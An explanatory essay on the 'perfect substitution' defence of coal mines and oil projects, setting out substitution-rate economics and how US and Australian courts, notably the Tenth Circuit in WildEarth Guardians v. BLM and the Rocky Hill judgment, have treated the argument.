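# The perfect-substitution defence of fossil fuel projects: why courts have rejected it, and what that offers AI regulators

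## What does it mean to say that a coal mine or oil field adds no emissions?

Perfect substitution is the assumption that if a government blocks a coal mine, an oil field or a pipeline, other suppliers will replace every unit of fuel the project would have supplied. Under this assumption, the world burns the same amount of fuel with or without the project, so the project adds no emissions. Companies and governments have relied on this assumption for years to defend new fossil fuel projects, and opponents have challenged it in court in the United States and Australia.

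The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the US agency that leases federal land for mining, gave one of the plainest statements of the perfect-substitution defence. In 2010, when it was considering four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it concluded that refusing them was not likely to lower US emissions from coal in the longer term, because "multiple other sources of coal" could supply the demand. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this passage and rejected the argument in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017).

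E&E News, reporting on the ruling, called perfect substitution a recurring agency argument, and a lawyer for the Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, said a similar analysis had appeared in every coal lease review BLM had handled over the past several years. Australian lawyers call this the market substitution argument, which Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy, two lawyers in Brisbane, summarise as "if we don't mine it, someone else will". Mining companies there use it before courts and planning bodies, and ministers use it too. According to The Conversation, environment minister Tanya Plibersek partly relied on it when opponents of two export coal mines took her to the Federal Court. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further, arguing that dirtier foreign coal would replace Australian coal and raise global emissions.

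Three separate claims tend to travel together under this heading.

One part of the claim is a forecast that other suppliers will replace the output. Evidence can support or undermine it, including how much spare capacity other mines have, what it costs them to produce, and whether buyers will pay more or burn less. The usual economic objection is that mines differ in cost, so if a low-cost producer drops out, a higher-cost one probably takes its place, the price rises and customers buy somewhat less. How much less depends on elasticities, the percentage changes in supply and demand that follow a 1% change in price. On this view, the likely result is partial substitution, in which other suppliers replace some of the lost output and total use falls by the rest.

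Another is the accounting claim that the project adds nothing to global emissions because others will replace its output. This claim requires more than the forecast, since others must replace all of the output, and the replacement fuel must cause as many emissions as the fuel it replaces.

The last claim is about responsibility. It holds that since the contribution is zero, the emissions are no reason to refuse the project. No market study can establish this claim, because the claim depends on the premise that a decision-maker should count only the difference a decision makes to the world total. Someone can accept the forecast but reject that premise because they think an unacceptable harm stays unacceptable whoever causes it. A decision-maker could also reject the forecast and still approve the mine. The Conversation's article points out that Plibersek could have argued that Australians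 were unwilling to bear the short-run costs of moving away from coal, whatever the effect on the climate. That political judgement would have been open to political attack, but it would not have depended on any prediction about Indonesian or Indian mines.

BLM began with a forecast about coal supply and, without much comment, turned it into a finding that leasing and not leasing were equivalent for the climate. It then listed that finding first among its reasons for offering the leases. Ministers have also used a more cautious version of the argument. When the Australian Conservation Foundation (ACF) challenged the approval of Adani's Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, the federal environment minister argued that he could not determine whether the mine would raise net global emissions, because other countries might supply the coal instead or might cut their own emissions. This version treats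 uncertainty about replacement, rather than a prediction of full replacement, as enough reason to disregard the emissions. In practice, that puts the burden of proof on the mine's opponents.

Critics call all of this the "drug dealer's defence". ACF's chief executive used the phrase about Carmichael, and so did the volunteer group that took Plibersek to court, in Pearls and Irritations' *Environment Minister resorts to 'drug dealer's defence' for coal mine approvals*. No court acquits a dealer because another dealer was available. The comparison challenges the claim about responsibility, but it doesn't fit the forecast well. According to The Conversation's article, street dealing takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so a newcomer quickly replaces anyone the police arrest. The forecast is therefore roughly right for drugs, even though the excuse fails. Coal mines are harder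 to replace like for like, so the forecast is weaker for coal.

### Counting a mine's emissions

Companies and regulators sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as diesel burnt in its trucks and methane escaping from the coal seam. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of the value chain, which for a coal mine mostly means customers burning the coal.

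Scope 3 made up about 95% of the emissions expected from Rocky Hill, a coal mine proposed near Gloucester in New South Wales. The company estimated that, over the life of the mine, Scope 1 emissions would be about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, Scope 2 0.2 million and Scope 3 36.3 million. The Scope 3 figure was an underestimate because it left out shipping the coal to its buyers. These figures come from *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), the judgment in which the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused the mine.

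A developer therefore has a strong interest in arguing that Scope 3 emissions should not count against its project, and it can do so in two ways. The first is to say that the emissions are someone else's responsibility. Gloucester Resources, the company behind Rocky Hill, argued that the court should not consider Scope 3 emissions at all, because under the Paris Agreement each country accounts for the emissions within its own borders, and foreign steel mills would burn the coal. The second is to accept that the emissions count but argue that they would happen even without the project. Gloucester Resources made this argument too, and it is the only one of the two that concerns substitution.

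The second argument turns on the difference between gross and net emissions. Gross emissions are everything released in producing and burning a project's fuel, with no deduction. Net emissions are the world's total with the project minus the world's total without it. If G stands for the project's gross emissions, R for the emissions that rivals would cause by supplying the same quantity of fuel, and s for the substitution rate (the share of the output that rivals really would replace), then

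net emissions = G − (s × R).

A fuller version would also subtract the emissions from any gas or other fuel that customers turned to instead. The accounting claim is demanding even in the short version, where net emissions are zero if s is 100% and R equals G. The court put Rocky Hill's gross emissions at no less than 37.8 million tonnes. If rival coal is equally dirty, the mine adds about 7.6 million tonnes at a substitution rate of 80%. At 95% it still adds 1.9 million, slightly more than its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions combined. These rates are illustrative, and nobody proposed them for Rocky Hill. Small departures from 100% matter more for a bigger project. BLM accepted that burning the coal from its Wyoming leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, so each percentage point below full substitution would add nearly 4 million tons a year, minus the emissions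 from any other fuels used instead.

The formula also explains Albanese's stronger claim. If rival coal is dirtier, R is larger than G, so under full replacement net emissions are negative and approving the mine would lower the world total. If rival coal is 10% dirtier, net emissions are zero at a substitution rate of about 91%. A developer who can show that rival coal is much dirtier therefore does not strictly need perfect substitution to argue that a mine adds no emissions.

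Economists call a related worry leakage, which occurs when a government restricts an emitting activity in one place and the activity moves to another place or producer. Leakage overlaps with market substitution, and litigants often plead them together. The substitution argument is that other fuel will replace the fuel a project would have supplied. In the climate cases, a leakage argument usually adds that production will move somewhere with laxer rules, so that restriction backfires. At Rocky Hill, the company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued both that investment would flow to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia and that not every country held its mines to Australian environmental standards.

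Every net figure depends on a forecast of what would happen without the project. In US law this is the no-action alternative, in which the agency does not approve the project. The New South Wales economic guidelines for mining similarly compare a project's costs and benefits with a base case in which it does not proceed. Nobody can observe either scenario. If an analyst assumes the same tonnage of coal in the no-action forecast as in the project forecast, the difference between them is zero, even if nobody has studied the market.

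### What the law asks of the decision-maker

The main US statute in these cases is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before any major action that significantly affects the environment. Courts describe this as a duty to take a "hard look". NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court in 2025, who called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Tenth Circuit noted that an agency may choose the more damaging option so long as it discloses its reasons and they are rational.

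Assuming perfect substitution shortens an agency's work under such a statute. If leasing and not leasing lead to the same emissions, the agency has no difference to analyse and no climate harm to disclose alongside the benefits of leasing.

The courts decided the coal cases under the law as it stood before 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes the act as designed to speed up approvals for both renewable and fossil fuel projects.

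New South Wales planning law requires a decision on whether a mine should go ahead, as well as disclosure of its impacts. Under the state's Environmental Planning and Assessment Act 1979, the consent authority (the minister, or a body acting for the minister) must grant or refuse consent to a large mine, and refusal on the merits is an ordinary outcome. Before deciding, the authority must weigh the mine's likely environmental, social and economic impacts, the suitability of the site, public submissions and the public interest. When the court decided Rocky Hill, a separate state policy on mining also required the authority to consider an assessment of greenhouse gas emissions, expressly including downstream ones.

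### Why courts answer the same argument differently

How a case reaches a court matters as much as the statute. In judicial review, a court checks whether somebody else's decision was lawful and rational, but does not remake it. The Tenth Circuit called its standard "very deferential". It presumed BLM's action was valid, left the burden of proof with the challengers, and considered whether the agency's process was rational, not whether the result was. When the evidence before an agency conflicts, judges may not replace its choice with their own.

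So a judge who strikes down a substitution argument on review has usually found that the agency did not support it, or reasoned badly in relying on it, and has not determined the true substitution rate. If BLM had modelled the coal market and found that replacement was close to complete, the same court would have had much less room to object. Likewise, when a reviewing court upholds a minister's reliance on substitution, it may have decided only that the minister was entitled to hold that view.

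In a merits appeal, the court decides the application afresh in place of the original decision-maker. In the Rocky Hill case, the Land and Environment Court exercised the minister's function. Chief Judge Brian Preston heard competing experts on coal demand and climate science, made his own findings about whether other mines would replace Rocky Hill's coal, and could also consider whether the emissions were acceptable at all. A court conducting judicial review seldom reaches that last question.

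In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, a barrister's paper on the judgment, Walker (2019) explains that a merits decision, despite this wider power, resolves the issues in one case on its own evidence and sets no legal precedent. She still expected Preston's reasoning to be highly influential. Merits appeals over coal mines are also rare in New South Wales. Both objectors and companies lose the right to one if the state's Independent Planning Commission holds a public hearing before deciding on the mine, as it usually does for mines of any size. The Rocky Hill case reached the court because the planning authorities had refused the mine and the company appealed.

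Judicial review has the opposite weakness. It can produce a rule that binds later agencies, yet it often leaves the disputed project untouched. When a court faults an agency's reasoning, the natural remedy is to send the decision back for better reasoning. The Tenth Circuit ordered BLM to revise its environmental study but did not cancel the leases, three of which were already being mined. BLM had told the judges that it would have gone ahead even if it had found a significant difference in emissions. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision is consistent with this approach. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that when a NEPA violation sends an agency back for more analysis, the court does not always have to set the approval aside in the meantime.

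An earlier Australian case shows that a coal mine can still be approved after a successful court challenge. In 2006 the Land and Environment Court found that the environmental assessment for the Anvil Hill coal mine in New South Wales was defective because it left out the emissions from burning the coal. The court declared the public exhibition of the assessment invalid, and the company did not appeal. According to Walker, the company added the missing assessment, put it on exhibition, and won approval soon after.

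## How much of a blocked project's output would other suppliers replace?

When a government blocks a coal mine, the mine's likely customers have to look for coal elsewhere. Other mines were already producing as much as was profitable at the old price, so buyers bid the price up. The higher price makes it profitable for those mines to dig more coal and leads some buyers to burn less. The price stops rising once the extra coal and the reduced use together match what the blocked mine would have produced.

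The substitution rate is the share of the gap that the extra coal fills. Write e_s for the elasticity of rivals' supply and e_d for the size of the elasticity of demand, leaving off its minus sign. Suppose the mine would have supplied w% of the market, where w is small, and that blocking it raises the price by x%. Rivals then produce e_s × x% more and buyers use e_d × x% less. The two responses have to add up to w%, so

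x = w / (e_s + e_d).

Rivals' part of the response is e_s × x. Dividing it by w gives the substitution rate:

s = e_s / (e_s + e_d).

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) use calculus to derive the same formula for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, a working paper from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. They call the substitution rate "market leakage".

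The size of the project, w, no longer appears in the formula. Blocking a small mine barely changes the price, but that change applies to every tonne in the market, so the unreplaced share of the mine's output is about the same as for a mine several times as big. Size matters only when the project makes up a large part of the market, where the substitution rate is lower because there are fewer rivals to respond.

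For s to reach 100%, either e_d must be zero, meaning that buyers ignore price, or e_s must be infinite, meaning that rivals can expand without limit at the same price. Prest and colleagues find both implausible for oil. Drivers can buy more efficient or electric cars, and if supply were infinitely elastic, swings in demand would never move the oil price. If rivals cannot produce more at a higher price, s is zero. If the two elasticities are equal, rivals replace half of the blocked output.

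The formula also assumes that the project would have gone ahead. If a mine costs more to run than its coal would fetch, blocking it changes nothing, because nobody would have dug the coal anyway. If the mine would be profitable, its own costs don't affect how much of its output other suppliers would replace. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) relies partly on federal land being a cheap source of fuel, so that producers who lose access to it must turn to more expensive sources. This is a fair explanation of why the price rises, but the size of the rise depends on how steeply costs climb among the producers who step in. Blocking a very cheap mine leaves them the same amount of output to replace as blocking a barely profitable one of the same size.

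### A worked example

In a hypothetical coal market of 1,000 million tonnes a year, with a supply elasticity (e_s) of 1.5 and a demand elasticity (e_d) of 0.3, a proposed mine would supply 4 million tonnes a year, or 0.4% of the market. Its gross emissions would be 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Blocking the mine raises the price by 0.4 / 1.8, or about 0.22%. Rivals then dig 0.33% more coal, which is 3.33 million tonnes, and buyers burn 0.07% less, which is 0.67 million tonnes. The substitution rate is therefore 1.5 / 1.8, or 83%, and if the rival coal is equally dirty, the mine's net emissions are about 1.7 million tonnes a year.

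A price rise of 0.22% can reduce coal use even though most power stations won't change their plans because of it. In a large market, a few buyers are always close to switching fuel or closing a plant, and a few mines are close to opening another seam, so a tiny price change alters some of their decisions. The elasticities describe the average response of the whole market. If a developer objects that 0.22% is too small for buyers to notice, the same objection applies to rival suppliers, and it's hard to see why they would produce 3.33 million tonnes of new coal in response.

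### Dirtier replacements and other fuels

Equal dirtiness was a convenience. Write r for the replacement fuel's emissions relative to the project's, per unit of energy (R/G in the earlier notation). The formula for net emissions becomes

net emissions = gross emissions × (1 − s × r).

Net emissions are zero when r = 1/s. In the worked example, r would have to be 1.2, meaning the replacement coal would have to be 20% dirtier than the blocked mine's coal to cancel the whole gain from blocking the mine. At a lower substitution rate, it would have to be dirtier still.

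This condition is hard to meet for oil. Prest and colleagues used a dataset of 586 oil and gas fields covering about two-thirds of world supply, and found that burning the final product accounts for 75% of a barrel's life-cycle emissions on average. These end-use emissions vary much less between fields than emissions from pumping and refining. If end-use emissions are the same, a 20% rise in the total requires the remaining quarter to rise by 80%. Some fields are that much dirtier. Canadian oil sands average 650 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel, compared with 520 for the world and 480 for Europe. But even if oil sands alone replaced average European oil, r would be about 1.35, and the substitution rate would have to exceed 74% before blocking the European field raised emissions.

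The time horizon can change which projects look clean. Methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only a short time in the atmosphere, so it counts for more over 20 years than over 100. The Permian Basin, the big oil region of Texas and New Mexico, is about average over 100 years but almost level with the oil sands over 20.

Buyers who use less coal may also burn something else in its place. Let a be the share of the lost coal use that they make up with another fuel, and b that fuel's emissions relative to the coal. The full expression is

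net emissions = gross emissions × (1 − s × r − (1 − s) × a × b).

Suppose that in the worked example buyers replace half of the lost coal use with gas, which causes half the emissions. The extra term is 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.04, and the mine's net emissions fall from 1.7 million tonnes to about 1.25 million. Prest and colleagues expect the term to be small for oil, because drivers have had few alternatives to petrol and an electric car causes only about a quarter to a third of a petrol car's emissions per mile. Blocked gas fields are a harder case because their customers may switch to coal, which is dirtier. This is partly why Prest and colleagues leave gas projects out.

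### What studies have found for oil and gas

Prest and colleagues based their estimate for oil on a review of the literature. They kept 21 estimates of the demand elasticity, which average 0.33 in size, and nine of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42. Where a study had measured demand for petrol, they halved its figure, because crude oil makes up about half the pump price. The averages give a substitution rate of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%.

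They then drew 10,000 pairs of elasticities at random from the two lists and combined them with emissions data for randomly chosen fields. On average, withdrawing a barrel of typical oil cut net emissions by 220 kg, or about 43% of the barrel's gross emissions, with a 95% range of 30 to 450 kg. Emissions fell in 98.68% of 1.53 million simulations with different kinds of blocked and replacement oil.

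That last figure is less certain than it looks, because it measures agreement among simulations built from the same 30 published numbers and would not reveal an error shared by the underlying studies. The paper also excludes three demand estimates as implausible, two of which, at 0.04 and 0.05, would have favoured the oil industry's argument. But even the estimate most favourable to the industry, a demand elasticity of 0.04, gives a substitution rate of 91% when combined with an average supply elasticity. About a tenth of the oil would still not be replaced.

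Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) found a lower rate for Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014) used a simple model of supply, demand and price. According to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*, they found that each extra barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrel, which implies a substitution rate of 40%. Emissions could rise by up to 110 million tonnes a year, compared with the State Department's upper figure of 27 million.

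The estimate drew a detailed critique, and in their reply Lazarus and Erickson (2014) stressed that their range ran from 0 to 110 million tonnes, depending on how much extra oil the pipeline caused producers to extract. The zero applies if oil sands companies would have extracted the same oil without the pipeline and transported it some other way, and it does not assume perfect substitution in the world market. Assessing a pipeline therefore requires a forecast of extraction in addition to the market forecast that a mine requires, and a developer can win on the first while losing on the second.

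Erickson and Lazarus also studied limits on fossil fuel leasing across all US federal land. *Impact of phasing out federal coal and oil leases on CO2 emissions and 2C goals* estimated that a phase-out could cut global emissions by 100 million tonnes a year by 2030. Later work, described in SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, gave a range of 4 million to 210 million tonnes for the same year. The low figure applies if the United States and other countries do little else about climate change, because other fossil fuels would then mostly fill the gap. The high figure applies if fossil fuel supplies are shrinking and cheap renewable energy is plentiful. The substitution rate therefore depends partly on policy, and a government that does nothing else about emissions makes the perfect-substitution defence closer to true.

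Brian Prest modelled a ban on federal leasing in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands* (2022). He found that, after allowing for replacement, the ban would cut emissions by about a quarter of the amount originally projected for the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule for power stations, and would cost the government $5 billion a year in royalties. Resources for the Future's *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?* (2024) reports his finding that a major long-term expansion of leasing would add 1.2 billion tonnes to global emissions through 2050, counting only onshore development.

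### How the official models work

US agencies have two models for making such forecasts, and courts have examined how the agencies use them. The Energy Information Administration's (EIA) National Energy Modeling System (NEMS) projects US energy production, use and prices decades ahead. It has separate coal supply curves by region, mining method and grade, each showing how much mines would produce at 11 different prices. EIA can also run NEMS with some supply removed, as it has done for new offshore oil and gas leases.

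It did this for the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the agency that leases the US seabed. BOEM uses its own smaller model, MarketSim, to estimate what offshore production would displace. BOEM's *Consumer Surplus and Energy Substitutes for OCS Oil and Gas Production* (2023) sets out the procedure. The analyst starts from a baseline forecast, traditionally a NEMS run without new offshore leases, and adds the oil and gas that new leases would yield, so that supply exceeds demand at the baseline prices. The software tries different prices for oil, gas, coal and electricity until all four markets balance, and then moves on to the next year. The energy that the new oil and gas displace is the energy that would replace them if the government held no lease sales.

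In simplified form, each supply or demand equation is

this year's quantity = constant × price^elasticity + (1 − γ) × last year's quantity,

where γ is the share of the market that can adjust within a year. For most kinds of equipment BOEM sets γ at one divided by the equipment's lifespan. A gas boiler in a shop or office lasts about 25 years, so commercial gas demand adjusts by 4% a year.

The model gives a substitution rate of about 90% for the Gulf of Mexico. In BOEM's *Economic Analysis Methodology* (2023) for its 2024–2029 leasing programme, imports replace 56–58% of the lost output, onshore production replaces 22–24%, and reduced demand accounts for 10–11%. That last share rises to 29% in a scenario for Cook Inlet in Alaska where the leases yield only gas. Although most of the lost output is replaced, BOEM states that replacement is not one for one. Its position has changed since 2016,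 when, according to Prest and colleagues, a BOEM report made the perfect-substitution argument.

Much of the gap between BOEM's 90% and the 56% that Prest and colleagues found probably arises because BOEM leaves out the fall in foreign consumption. When the United States imports a barrel to replace Gulf oil, the barrel may be newly pumped, or a foreign buyer may have given it up because the price rose. BOEM counts both as replacement, although world consumption falls in the second case. Putting MarketSim's own long-run elasticities for the rest of the world (0.28 for oil supply and 0.15 for demand) into the formula gives a replacement rate of 65%.

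The narrower count also affects the emissions result. BOEM estimates that, in a scenario with five lease sales and mid-level activity, producing the Gulf oil and gas would release 9.5 million tonnes, while producing the substitutes would release 126.9 million, because they cause more emissions per unit. This effect of r offsets much of the gain from lower US demand. Within the United States, total emissions are very close with and without leasing. When BOEM includes foreign markets, it finds that emissions are lower without the sales.

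#### Where the models are weak

BOEM added foreign oil consumption to its estimates after a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that it must either quantify the resulting emissions or explain why it could not. Its treatment of foreign demand is still crude. In BOEM's model, foreign oil demand responds only to the oil price, so the model leaves out drivers in China or India who would switch to electricity if it got cheaper. The model bases the speed at which foreign buyers adjust on the age of American cars. It covers gas and coal only as US markets with imports and exports, and it assumes an elasticity of 1.0 for demand for US coal exports. *MarketSim 2020 Updates* (Price and Ehrnschwender, 2021) describes consulting three academic experts, on whom BOEM relied for several oil supply figures, including the one for the rest of the world.

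Another weakness is the treatment of time. Demand hardly responds to price in the short run, because people keep the cars and boilers they have, but it responds more over decades as they replace them. Prest and colleagues argue that this calculation should use long-run elasticities, and a new mine or oil field does run for decades. MarketSim moves gradually from short-run to long-run responses, but oil producers adjust by 15% a year and most oil users by 9% or less, so supply responds faster than demand at first. With the rest-of-world figures alone, the equations imply a substitution rate of about 76% in the first year, falling towards 65% later. An analyst who paired a long-run supply elasticity with a short-run demand elasticity would get a rate higher than either of these.

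BOEM (2026) takes MarketSim's baseline from EIA's main forecast, which is built on current laws and policies and so leaves out any climate policy that governments have yet to adopt. In the 2026 edition, EIA renamed this forecast from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline" because readers kept mistaking it for the most likely future. BOEM still used it, and took the later growth in non-US oil supply from an outlook by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

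BOEM's tests suggest that the choice of baseline matters only moderately. *Implications of Changes to MarketSim Baseline* (2025) reports that raising or lowering all supply and demand by 10% changed almost nothing, while a baseline with more electrification and efficiency raised the share of lost output offset by reduced demand from 9.6% to 12.5%. But the tests used the same elasticities for each baseline, which limits how much the result can change. In SEI's study, different assumptions about climate policy changed the result about fiftyfold. A baseline with lower oil demand could also move the substitution rate either way. Electric cars make oil demand more responsive to price, which lowers the rate, but Prest and colleagues point out that falling demand may also leave the market on a flatter part of the supply curve, where rival producers respond more.

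### The strongest case for high substitution

The developer's substitution argument is strongest for coal. Oil producers face steeply rising costs as they expand, whereas coal is abundant and many mines can produce more at close to their present cost. NEMS supply curves support this for the United States. In 2023 BOEM derived a supply elasticity of 4.39 from them, roughly ten times the average that Prest and colleagues found for oil. BOEM's *Interim Market Simulation Model (MarketSim) and the Offshore Environmental Cost Model (OECM) Updates Documentation* (2026) uses newer data and lowers the estimate to 2.83, which is still very high.

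Demand may also respond weakly to price. A power company that has already built a coal plant will usually keep running it if coal prices rise slightly. A binding cap on the power sector's emissions could also weaken the response, because the cap would determine how much coal the plants burned. The table applies the formula to both supply figures. The two lower demand elasticities are illustrative, and the highest is the one BOEM uses for US industry.

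| Demand elasticity (size) | Substitution rate if supply elasticity is 4.39 | Substitution rate if supply elasticity is 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 90% |
| 1.47 | 75% | 66% |

A coal developer could reasonably use this evidence to defend a substitution rate above 90%, at least for a US mine and for the years before power companies replace their plants. The evidence is weaker for Australian export coal, which competes with mines in other countries. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, BOEM's revision lowers the rate by only about three percentage points but raises the mine's net emissions by half, from 6.4% to 9.6% of gross emissions. BLM expected burning its Wyoming coal to emit 382 million tons a year, so the revision would raise net emissions from roughly 24 million to 37 million tons a year, not counting any switch to gas.

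High substitution also makes the quality of the replacement coal more important. At a rate of 94%, rival coal would need to be only 7% dirtier for the project to add no net emissions. This is the strongest version of the developer's argument, and it depends on facts about particular mines. At Rocky Hill, where about 95% of the expected emissions were Scope 3, a rival mine selling coal of the same quality would need Scope 1 and 2 emissions almost two and a half times as high to be 7% dirtier overall. A developer could more easily reach 7% by showing that the rival coal held less energy, so customers had to burn more of it.

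## Why did a US appeals court call the assumption irrational in 2017?

For its Wyoming leases, BLM offered no supply curves and no estimate of how buyers respond to price. It assumed that other mines would replace all the coal lost if it refused the leases. In September 2017 a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit unanimously held that this was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard US courts use to overturn agency decisions. The panel found that BLM had no evidence for the assumption and, separately, that the assumption contradicted basic economics.

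### What BLM decided, and why

The four tracts lay beside Arch Coal's Black Thunder and Peabody Energy's North Antelope Rochelle, two surface mines near Wright, Wyoming. The tracts held about two billion tons of recoverable coal. BLM expected the leases to extend mining by about four years at Black Thunder and nine at North Antelope Rochelle, without raising the mines' combined output of 230 million tons a year. That output was about 19.7% of US coal production, and burning it released 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. Without the leases, both mines would close once they had dug the coal they already held.

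BLM reasoned that population and electricity demand would grow and that coal would remain the country's largest source of power, so coal use would not fall whatever happened to these two mines. WildEarth Guardians objected during the public comment period that other mines would struggle to replace that much coal at the same price, and that higher coal prices would help cleaner sources compete. BLM replied that limiting "one or even several points of fuel supply" would not affect coal use because the country had so many suppliers.

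BLM's reasoning left out the effect of the leases on the price of coal. BLM had a forecast of how much coal the country would burn, but it needed to know how much less the country would burn without the leases, and growth in total use doesn't show that. If rising demand adds 10% to coal use and the loss of two mines takes off 2%, coal use still grows, even though refusing the leases has cut emissions. The court called BLM's reasoning a "long logical leap" because BLM had to presume either that losing the supply would not raise the price, or that a higher price would not lead any buyer to switch to another fuel.

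WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club sued in 2012. A federal district court in Wyoming upheld the leases without specifically addressing the substitution point, and the groups appealed on that point alone. The mining companies argued that the appeal should be dismissed because the injuries to the groups' members were only local and unrelated to climate change. The appeals court ruled that damage to the members' enjoyment of the Thunder Basin National Grassland was enough for it to hear the case, so the groups did not first have to prove that the leases would worsen climate change.

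### The evidential ground

NEPA requires an agency's study to contain enough information for a reasoned choice between the alternatives. The Tenth Circuit found that BLM had cited only its own unsupported statements as evidence that other mines could fill the gap. The agency had not examined how much coal the country had, how fast mines could dig it, or how much more coal from elsewhere would cost than coal from the Powder River Basin.

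Wyoming, which had joined the case on BLM's side, offered a better argument on appeal. It said the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the same basin, where mining is just as cheap, so the price would not move. The court rejected this because BLM had never said it. BLM had pointed to mines outside the basin, and the judges were reviewing the agency's reasons, not reasons its allies thought of later. Wyoming's argument would also have been awkward for BLM, which controls much of the basin. Many of the substitute mines would probably have needed BLM leases, and an agency can't easily treat as inevitable something it would have to approve.

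One of BLM's main sources also contradicted it. The agency had relied on the 2008 edition of the EIA's annual energy forecast for its picture of rising demand. In the same forecast, EIA had tested what would happen if mining and rail costs changed:

| EIA scenario for 2030, compared with its main forecast | Delivered coal price | Coal consumption | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High coal costs | 52% higher | 16% lower | −0.31 |
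| Low coal costs | 29% lower | 7% higher | −0.24 |

The last column, which is not in the opinion, is the change in consumption divided by the change in price. EIA varied the costs of supplying coal, so the results give a fair idea of how buyers respond, though simple division is rough for changes this large. Using logarithms instead gives about −0.42 and −0.20. By either method, the response is modest but well away from zero.

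It is also consistent with a lot of substitution. With a demand elasticity of 0.3 and the two official estimates of US coal supply elasticity discussed earlier, rivals would replace about 88% to 92% of the lost coal, after allowing for the two mines' large share of the market. On BLM's figures, not burning the rest would avoid roughly 30 to 45 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The true saving would be lower, because utilities would burn some gas instead and because rail freight is part of the delivered price, so a rise in the mine price would raise the delivered price by a smaller percentage. The evidence before BLM therefore undercut the assumption of perfect substitution but did not show that substitution was low.

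BLM conceded in its appeal brief that a higher price might reduce demand for coal, but argued that growing demand for electricity would override the effect. The judges found no sign that BLM had weighed these two effects against each other before it decided. The argument also repeats the original mistake, since demand for electricity would grow with or without the leases.

The court accepted that contradictory evidence alone does not invalidate an agency's decision. BLM lost on this ground because it had no data to support its assumption.

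### The logical ground

The panel added that it would have ruled against BLM even if the agency had had enough data, because the assumption was irrational in itself. BLM had made most of the argument against it in its own decisions to offer the leases, where it praised Powder River Basin coal as cheap and predicted that the replacement would be "more costly" and worse for the environment. In a concurring opinion, Judge Baldock reasoned that refusing the leases would remove about a fifth of the nation's coal supply, that the replacement would cost more, and that buyers would therefore want less coal, so burning it would do less harm to the climate.

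Perfect substitution would still have been possible if rivals could expand without limit at the same cost, but BLM had said that the replacement coal would be more expensive. It could not then rationally hold that buyers would pay more and still burn exactly as much. The majority said more broadly that the assumption contradicted "basic economic principles", but an agency with good evidence of constant costs would not be making BLM's mistake.

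Inside Climate News' *Court Orders New Climate Impact Analysis for 4 Gigantic Coal Leases* raised a different objection, that if leases for mines this big had no effect on the climate, then presumably nobody could ever be told to leave coal in the ground. That is a good reason to distrust the substitution argument, though it doesn't refute it for any one mine. Other suppliers might be able to replace the coal if a government closed any one mine, but not if it closed them all.

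#### Why deference did not save the agency

The Tenth Circuit had no earlier NEPA ruling on when an agency's assumption becomes unreasonable, so it turned to *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanent stores for nuclear waste would never leak. The Supreme Court accepted this assumption, which sounds at least as bold as BLM's, after considering three factors: the assumption had a limited purpose and did not decide between alternatives, the Commission's overall estimate overstated the environmental effects, and the subject lay "at the frontiers of science", where judges defer most to agencies.

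BLM did badly on all three. In each of its four decisions, it began its reasons for leasing with the claim that refusal was unlikely to affect coal use, which suggested to the judges that the claim was critical to the outcome. Its analysis also seemed to understate the effect on the climate. The majority did not think the question was at the frontier of science, because BLM accepted that climate change was real and could have used NEMS, the government's energy model.

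Judge Baldock objected to the majority's treatment of the last factor. He wrote that the case was about economics, so the court did not need to comment on whether climate science was settled, and that BLM had described it as unsettled in parts of its own study. He would have left such questions to agencies. He still agreed with the majority about the economic error, so his objection did not help BLM.

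BLM also asked the court to defer to its expertise in coal markets. The court doubted that BLM had much, since it had borrowed its economic analysis from EIA and the Department of Energy. The judges did not need to settle the point, because BLM had given no reasoning for them to defer to beyond noting that EIA expected coal demand to rise.

### What the court did not require

The court rejected the environmental groups' argument that BLM had ignored readily available modelling tools. NEPA does not prescribe how an agency must reach its decisions, and the groups had not asked for modelling when they commented on the draft study. The ruling left BLM free to support its conclusion in some other way. In E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, a lawyer for WildEarth Guardians said "the tools are there" and hoped that the agency would now do the analysis.

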